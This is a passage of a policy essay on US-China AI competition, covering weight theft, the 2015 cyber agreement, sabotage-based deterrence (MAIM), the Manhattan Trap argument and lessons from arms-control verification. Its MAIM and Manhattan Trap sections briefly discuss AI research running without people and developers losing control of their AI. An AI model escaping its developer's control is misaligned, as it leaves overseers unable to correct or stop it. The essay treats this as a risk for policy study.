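Theft can make the leader less careful even if the thief never overtakes it. In the two-team model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. If theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent.

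How long a theft narrows the leader's advantage depends on what the thief took. Stealing a model's weights closes the gap at once, but the gap reopens when the leader trains its next model, unless the thief can use the stolen model to speed up its own research. Research secrets take longer to use, but they can help with every later model. A developer that relies on distillation needs continued access to the teacher model, which the model's owner can try to cut off.

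Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that easy copying should discourage racing because it makes winning less valuable. A laboratory has less reason to rush if its rival will have an equally good model a few weeks later. In the two-team model, this corresponds to lower enmity, because coming second is less bad. If copying halved both the enmity, to 0.25, and the lead, to 0.1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

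The worked example with two states shows how large this effect could be. Suppose copying moves 20 points from the winner to the loser, so that they get 80 and 40. Racing alone is then worth 64 − 0.2D, where D is the cost of a disaster, and mutual restraint is still worth 58.8 − 0.02D. The prisoner's dilemma now becomes a stag hunt when D is about 29, down from about 118, so two states that were only moderately afraid of a disaster would both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

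Which effect is stronger depends on how soon the copy arrives. If a rival can offer the same model cheaply within a month, the leading company's profits may suffer, so copying does reduce the commercial prize. In cyber operations, however, the leader might do everything it wanted in that month. Copying would then make the lead much shorter but barely reduce the prize, which is the most dangerous combination.

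Copying also affects how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by pausing. If Chinese developers depend on American models, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, slower American progress slows them too. But theft of the newest weights would immediately erase a three-month lead that could otherwise be used for safety work. An American government that wanted its laboratories to slow down would therefore have a strong reason to secure their weights first.

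### When spying makes a rivalry safer

A government that knows little about its rival may race against a threat that doesn't exist, as the United States did over the supposed missile gap. In 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites helped correct that mistake. Soviet assurances could hardly have done so, since American officials had no reason to believe them.

The stag hunt explains why such a correction can matter. In the worked example, a government had to be 68 percent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back, so at 60 percent it would race. If its intelligence service finds no secret programme and its confidence rises to 75 percent, it will hold back, even though neither state's weapons or preferences have changed. Good evidence on whether Beijing is pooling compute for a sprint to AGI could change Washington's decision in the same way.

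This works only if the reassuring intelligence is true and leaders act on it, which they failed to do in 1961. Spies may also discover that the rival really is racing, or that the two sides are nearly level, which in the two-team model makes the leading team less careful.

Some methods of spying create an opportunity for theft. An agent inside a laboratory's network might be able to copy the model, which nobody can do from satellite photographs of a data centre. Treaty inspections raise a similar worry, because inspectors can be spies.

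### The cyber agreement of 2015

The United States and China have already tried to limit theft by agreement. In September 2015, days before Xi Jinping visited Washington, President Obama called the alleged theft of American trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. On 25 September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage, according to Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015).

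The narrow wording left both governments free to hack each other for military or political intelligence. It also did not cover companies that stole on their own initiative or employees who walked out with documents.

The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to cooperate with each other's investigations as far as their own laws allowed, according to Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well this was working. The agreement provided for no inspections and set no penalty for a breach.

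The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for the Chinese state. SecurityWeek reports that FireEye attributed 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 to these groups, including 182 against American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. In *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), Reuters reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

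The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye offered several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hacking under central control, which may have ended some theft by units acting for their own profit. Security companies and the press had exposed Chinese hackers in 2013. In May 2014, the US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

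Even if these explanations are right, the agreement may have had a small effect. The threat of sanctions may have produced both the promise and part of the restraint. Xi may also have found it easy to promise something that his military reforms were already bringing about.

It is also unclear how far theft itself fell. FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about, largely from organisations that had hired it, so hackers who got better at hiding would have disappeared from its figures. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, found that Chinese state hackers had become stealthier, partly in response to public exposure. Some activity had also shifted from the United States to other parts of Asia. The intrusions never stopped completely, and FireEye's summary, reprinted in Strategic Study India (2016), lists 13 China-based groups that broke into companies in the United States,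 Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

By late 2018, the US government had concluded that the 2015 agreement was no longer working. In November, the US Trade Representative reported that China was still supporting cyber theft from American companies. In December, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers who, it said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their activity violated the agreement, and China denied the charges. Relations had worsened over tariffs by then, so China had less reason to comply and the US had less reason to overlook a breach. But the hacking in the indictment began years before the agreement and continued until 2018, so this group may never have stopped.

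The record offers some evidence that states limit theft when they expect to suffer consequences for it, but much less that they keep a promise to limit theft without that expectation.

### What a pact on AI models would need

The 2015 US-China promise depended on the thief's motive, which would not work for frontier models. A state that copied the weights of a strong hacking model could say it wanted them for national defence, which the promise allowed. This claim would be hard to disprove, because the same model is useful to companies and armies. A new pact would have to protect the model itself, for example by forbidding either government to take unpublished weights for any purpose.

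It would also have to cover more people. Ding was an employee who copied documents he already had access to, and the evidence the jury heard did not satisfy the judge that he did it for Beijing. Governments could promise to prosecute such people and to stop local companies from using the stolen material. This would be stronger than promising not to "knowingly support" theft, because a government could no longer use having only looked away as an excuse.

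A ban on stealing model weights would probably be harder to agree on if it also covered distillation. Both the United States and China could call taking weights theft, but China regards distillation as normal practice, many developers elsewhere use it, and the American complaint is mainly about broken contracts. The two governments could handle distillation separately, perhaps by helping companies shut down fraudulent accounts.

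Enforcement would depend on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a theft and on whose orders. A laboratory first has to notice that its weights have been stolen. It can compare them with its own if the thief publishes them, but not if the thief runs them in secret. Investigators then have to identify the thief, which is harder, and show that a government was behind the theft, which is harder still. In the Ding case, they had a named employee, records of his uploads and more than two years to prepare, but the judge still found the link to the state unproven.

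Intelligence agencies may have better evidence than prosecutors do, but showing it can reveal how they got it. If they withhold it, the accused government can dismiss the charge as unsupported, as China did in 2018. The two governments could agree in advance on what counts as proof and on a deadline for answering requests for information. They could also let technical experts from both countries, or from a third, examine the evidence in private. A guilty government could still refuse to cooperate, but the other side would learn something from its refusal.

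Because attribution often fails, the penalty would have to be large to deter theft. Suppose a laboratory notices half of all thefts and investigators can prove who was responsible for 40 percent of those. A thief then faces a penalty only one time in five. It also keeps the model, since nobody can be sure it has deleted every copy. The penalty would therefore have to be more than five times the model's value to the thief. Few governments would threaten that much over a single theft, and fewer would be believed. Better security makes theft harder to attempt and easier to notice, so less depends on the pact.

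The two governments would also need a better measure of compliance than one security company's count of its own cases. Laboratories could report attempted thefts confidentially to their own governments, using common definitions, so that officials could tell a real fall in attempts from a fall in detection. The pact should still allow satellite photography and other ways of following a rival's progress, because each government would need them to check whether the other was holding back.

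## Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

If American laboratories secured their model weights well enough to prevent theft, a rival that had fallen behind could no longer catch up by copying them. It could still try to stop the leader with a preventive attack, which weakens an adversary before it becomes a greater threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the prospect of such attacks could keep the great powers from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

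*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival become able to dominate it permanently. If every power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

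### How the threat would work

MAIM deters by denial, because rivals disable an AI project before it can succeed, whereas MAD deters by punishment, because a state that launches its missiles gets missiles back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state making this threat does not need weapons that would survive a first strike. It can also stay anonymous, because the prospect of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who causes the loss.

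Unlike arms control, the simplest form of MAIM does not require the rival's consent, because each state can spy on the other and prepare cyberattacks on its own. If a state sees a dangerous project, it starts with covert sabotage and can move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this sequence an escalation ladder, and each step gives the rival a chance to back down. The proposal also favours building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

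Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They think this could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, or cause the developer to lose control of its AI.

For MAIM to work, a rival has to see the project in time and be able to disable it. The developer must believe the threat, and the response has to stay limited. Critics have challenged all four conditions.

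### Seeing the project in time

Better algorithms are harder to observe than chips and data centres, which are fairly visible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A state that watched only for large buildings could miss such an advance.

A rival may also not know what to watch for. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a developer could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that. A cycle of AI improving AI might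 also finish before a rival had identified it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line, the point at which a state will act, can be vague and still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested this threat.

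Vagueness makes a developer more cautious, but it doesn't help the other side find out what the developer is doing, which is the harder problem. Anthropic already uses its own AI heavily in research, so outsiders could mistake a move to full automation for more of the same.

### Disabling the project

The argument that sabotage would work depends on frontier AI being concentrated. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

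MIRI doubts that sabotage would stop an AI project. A developer can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or spread training over many sites.

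The threat of delay may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, that a state which stops voluntarily loses its programme just as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might do better to carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful, because a developer would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but slowing a race is a more modest aim than deterring it.

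The threat also depends on projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggests, among other policies, that people who favour MAIM not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. That policy conflicts directly with protecting weights from theft.

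### Making a believable threat without starting a war

A state that threatens sabotage can be threatened in return. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear review of 2018, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might expect this and ignore China's threat. Governments also regard training AI as normal business but firing missiles at data centres as an act of war.

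Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would change their minds once they understood the stakes, as they did about nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state could show its resolve by starting low on the escalation ladder. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, because frightened states would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine. This is a fair point about states' motives, but they also expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" a rival's project, which would make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

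A threat of sabotage is hard to keep both credible and restrained. MIRI argues that if covert sabotage only delays a project, a state that wants to deter a determined rival will have to threaten wider harm, which turns MAIM from a strategy of denial into one of punishment. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are fairly safe but weak deterrents, and the stronger steps could start a war.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates how likely the whole chain is to hold if the United States is ahead:

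| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence** | about 70% |
| **If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months** | about 60% |
| **If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war** | about 60% |
| **All three** | about 25% |

These are one person's judgements, but they show why someone can find every step likely and still expect MAIM to fail.

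### The Manhattan Trap

The same fear of preventive attack can also be an argument against racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, it accepts the two assumptions behind these proposals: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, care most about survival and understand what is at stake.

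If both assumptions are true, China and Russia understand the danger too and may attack before the project is complete. A decisive advantage would also require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower their own government.

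Better security would not solve this problem for the United States. If China can steal the project's results, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to see why superintelligence matters, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could hide its project, which they think unlikely given its size. Or China could expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

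They conclude that the two states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. (Their table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, which contradicts their text.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above one in nine, or about 11 percent, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. The earlier worked example with D at 200 required 68 percent, so the low threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race.

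Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one. Their argument shows that a race is dangerous under its supporters' own assumptions, but a government still needs some evidence that its rival is holding back before it can do the same.

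### Would AI upset the nuclear balance?

Both MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* assume that superintelligence might cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the danger. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their essays.

Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive even superintelligence, because an attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of parts of the operation would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse it. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough to protect the attacker, because the other state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them into its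 ports by underwater drone. North Korea is very hard to invade despite its tiny economy. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could tolerate coming second in AI, and the strongest motive for a preventive attack would disappear.

Mueller replies, in effect, that an attack depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that its missiles were about to become useless might strike even if it was wrong. But he notes that China might not want to stop American research, because it could let the Americans succeed first, steal the results and use them better.

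Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how close the other is, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. MAIM would reduce the danger Brundage describes but could prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

Other RAND papers propose ways to promote stability without threatening sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience is nearly the opposite of what MAIM requires, which is that each side's projects remain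 easy to disable. It removes a reason to attack but does not by itself encourage either side to slow down.

### A data centre that grows tenfold

If Huawei's data centre at Horinger grew tenfold, from about 7 to 70 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, Washington would be alarmed. American satellites could probably follow the construction, but the site might be serving chatbot customers, training an ordinary model or preparing for a recursion. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside are enough to distinguish civilian from military use.

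An example with invented numbers shows how this uncertainty affects the threat. Suppose one such expansion in ten is part of a bid for dominance, and American intelligence raises the alarm for 80 percent of real bids and 20 percent of harmless expansions. Out of 100 expansions, it would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 31 percent of its alarms would be right.

Suppose also that an attack stops the project half the time, and that the expected retaliation would do the United States 20 units of harm. If an unanswered bid would do 100 units of harm, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of a real bid is above 40 percent. An alarm is wrong more than two times in three, so Washington would wait, and Beijing would have little reason to take its threats seriously. If the bid would do 200 units of harm, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and Washington would attack even though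 the alarm was probably false. Inspections that cut the rate of false alarms from 20 to 2 percent would make an alarm right 82 percent of the time. The threat would then be credible in the first case, and an attack would be much less likely to hit the wrong target in the second.

China could try to avoid an attack by showing what the site was for. Refusing would look suspicious but prove little, because companies and armies have other reasons for secrecy.

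### Whether MAIM can do without verification

Hendrycks and colleagues present the threat of sabotage as a way to get verification. A state that fears attack has a reason to let inspectors in. Wary rivals would probably not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable forms of MAIM include verification.

MIRI finds this strategy circular. A state would demand inspections by threatening to attack any project that crossed the red line, but without inspections it can't tell which projects have crossed it. The state could instead threaten a rival's other assets until the rival opened its data centres, but MIRI considers blackmail on that scale unprecedented.

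MIRI would rather move the red line to something easier to see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. The expansion at Horinger could then be a violation whatever its purpose. This rule would be easier to enforce, but it would prohibit many harmless data centres and delay some of AI's benefits.

MAIM can therefore start without verification, since states already spy on each other and can launch cyberattacks. But they need verification to distinguish a bid for dominance from a cloud service. Delaney thinks that whether the arrangement could last for years also depends on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to break out first.

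An agreement would also change what an attack means. Brundage distinguishes a strike on a state that has broken defined safety and security standards from one that happens partly because no such standards exist. In the first case, the target would have known the standards in advance and could have avoided the strike by meeting them.

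## Why arms control is rare, and what past treaties show about inspection

Safety and security standards for AI projects would reduce the risk of attack only if each government could check whether the other was meeting them. Rival states have seldom agreed on how to verify compliance, and most have armed without agreed limits, despite the expense. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of global output.

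### Adequate verification

No inspection system catches every violation, but few treaties need one that does. In the 1970s, American officials called verification "adequate" if it would reveal any violation that mattered militarily early enough for the United States to respond. One hidden bomb hardly changes the balance when a treaty allows each side a hundred nuclear weapons, but it changes the balance a great deal when the treaty allows none, so a ban needs closer monitoring than a high limit.

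The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the agency estimates is needed for one bomb. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a loss. They usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material. Critics say that a bomb may need as little as an eighth of the amount the agency assumes, and that modern enrichment plants work much faster than those the agency had in mind when it set its timetable.

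A standard for AI would similarly need to specify how much compute matters, how likely inspectors should be to detect its misuse, and how quickly they should detect it. The deadline for detection would have to be shorter than the time needed for breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and building the restricted capability before others can respond. The compute threshold would also need regular revision as algorithms improved.

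### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races puzzle economists because two rivals could negotiate the outcome that a race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting in enough inspectors. But inspectors also see other things, and a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may reveal how to attack the base. The conflict between showing enough to prove compliance and showing so much that a rival gains an advantage is called the transparency-security trade-off.

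In their model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. In each round, A can either act against B, for example by attacking or building up its own forces, or offer to divide whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then secretly decides whether to arm. Arming costs k and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. If arming has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Under a deal, A makes B more generous offers in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches B cheating.

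B will keep the deal if the expected loss from discovery is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total a deal saves the two states, and so the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round. B loses the reward if A detects the programme or if the programme succeeds, because success becomes public.

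As an invented example, suppose the dispute is worth 1 in each round and δ is 0.9, so all the rounds together are worth 10. Without a deal, A starts an arms race that leaves A with 5 and B with 3, so a deal saves 2. The weapon would raise B's total from 3 to 8. If λ is 0.3 and k is 0.1, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 = 1.25. The expected loss equals this gain when τ is about 56 percent. If A's satellites and spies can detect cheating that reliably, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they can't, a deal requires B to let inspectors in.

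Inspections bring in the other half of the trade-off. Suppose that, with what its inspectors have learned, A could expect W from a conflict instead of 5. A deal has to be worth at least as much to the two states as what they could get by breaking it. The current round is worth 1 to them jointly. After that, A could exploit what it had learned, or B could shut the inspectors out and arm, which would be worth 3.95 to B. These amounts have to fit within the 10 available:

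1 + 0.9W + 3.95 ≤ 10

W can therefore be at most about 5.6. Inspections that shifted half a point from B to A could support a deal. They would have to detect at least 67 percent of cheating, though, because a weakened B has more to gain from the weapon. Inspections that shifted a full point would rule out a deal even if they detected all cheating.

If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This is encouraging for AI, where a breach might bring a large advantage, but it depends on two assumptions that AI may not satisfy. The first is that B can make only modest progress in one round, whereas an AI project might advance suddenly. The second is that A never mistakes innocent activity for cheating.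 Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, since a state may be punished even if it complies.

### Testing the theory on Iraq and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on negotiations over Iraq's weapons between 1990 and 2003, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

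Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington also had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

During the Cold War, both superpowers worried about what inspectors might see. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer places to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered only weapons that each side could watch from outside.

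The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a few rivalries. The evidence also comes largely from what officials said about inspections, and a government that didn't want a treaty could use the risk of spying as an excuse. Political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make rivals readier to sign, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a later book by Vaynman.

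### Technologies in the dead zone

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies them by two features. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more secrets an inspector is likely to come across.

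They applied this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections. |
| **Military use is hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Treaties need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Treaties almost always fail. |

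Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

The most useful evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. Washington asked to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked different from space rockets, and the two sides agreed to limits without inspections. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but spacecraft then took on more civilian and military tasks, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. As these uses grew,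 three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Spy satellites had improved by the 1970s too, and Coe and Vaynman credit them for the missile agreement. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence reports of the time put more weight on the visible differences between the rockets. Both changes made outside monitoring easier, so the case supports the general theory better than it supports either explanation alone.

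### Five attempts at control

| Agreement | What it counted | How states checked | What inspectors could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Large warships, by tonnage and gun size | Spies and newspapers | Nothing, as there were no inspectors | Held down battleship building until the mid-1930s |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Nuclear materials and plants | An international authority would have run or inspected them | Much of Soviet industry | Never adopted |
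| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Nothing | Voluntary reports | Nothing, as there were no inspectors | A large secret Soviet programme |
| **INF Treaty, 1987, and START, 1991** | Missiles, and under START also bombers and warheads | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Parts of missile bases and factories | Large reductions; INF ended in 2019 |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993** | Listed chemicals, stockpiles and plants | Declarations and inspections | Chemical plants, with some secrets covered | Destruction of all declared stockpiles; violations by Syria |

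The Washington Naval Treaty worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". Spies might have missed a small excess in tonnage, but it would hardly have mattered. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so an air treaty would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. General hostility cannot fully explain these failures, because the same powers agreed on naval limits in the same years.

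The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no state could have used its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of American bombs first, with controls to follow. It refused the plan, partly because inspectors would have opened a closed country to foreigners, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Timing was also a problem, because the United States wanted to keep its advantage until the checks worked, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to catch up in the meantime.

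The Biological Weapons Convention avoided the trade-off by having no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Defectors began to expose the programme in 1989. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention's own procedures never exposed it. Later negotiators tried to add a verification system, but the United States rejected their proposal, partly to protect its companies' secrets.

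The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show that a better inspection design can make a deal possible. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were small and mobile, so satellites could lose track of them. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The Americans then proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect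 the country.

START, which cut long-range nuclear forces, used similar methods. Baker describes inspectors counting missiles and measuring their length, while soft covers hid the details of the warheads. The treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, only at sites the host had declared. Countries relied on satellites and spies to search for secret sites. Baker finds one accusation of serious secret cheating in the history of INF, START and its successor, New START. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and five years later the United States left the treaty.

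The Chemical Weapons Convention had to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones, because the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. For short-notice "challenge" inspections, it therefore allows "managed access", which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. Inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter, and the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not being used to violate the treaty. Managed access helped make the treaty acceptable to industry, but it is largely untested in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

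### What inspectors missed and governments tolerated

The IAEA has a good record at the facilities states declare to it, but it had a poor record of detecting secret ones. Baker reports that no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the agency's standard inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while those inspections were going on. The system's designers meant it to check known sites, not to look for hidden ones. After Iraq came close to a bomb in the early 1990s, the agency began to negotiate additional agreements that let its inspectors visit suspicious places. It still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

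Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger IAEA system, or of the INF and START systems. However, few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them. Good inspections may have deterred cheating, or the states that accepted them may never have intended to cheat. The record would also omit any violation that was successfully kept secret.

Detecting a violation is useful only if a government then acts on it. NIPP, an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP 2026). The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty five years before withdrawing from it, which fits this view, though it also spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons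 Convention, and the other members later suspended some of its rights under the treaty.

Good verification cannot keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

### US-Russian arms control after New START

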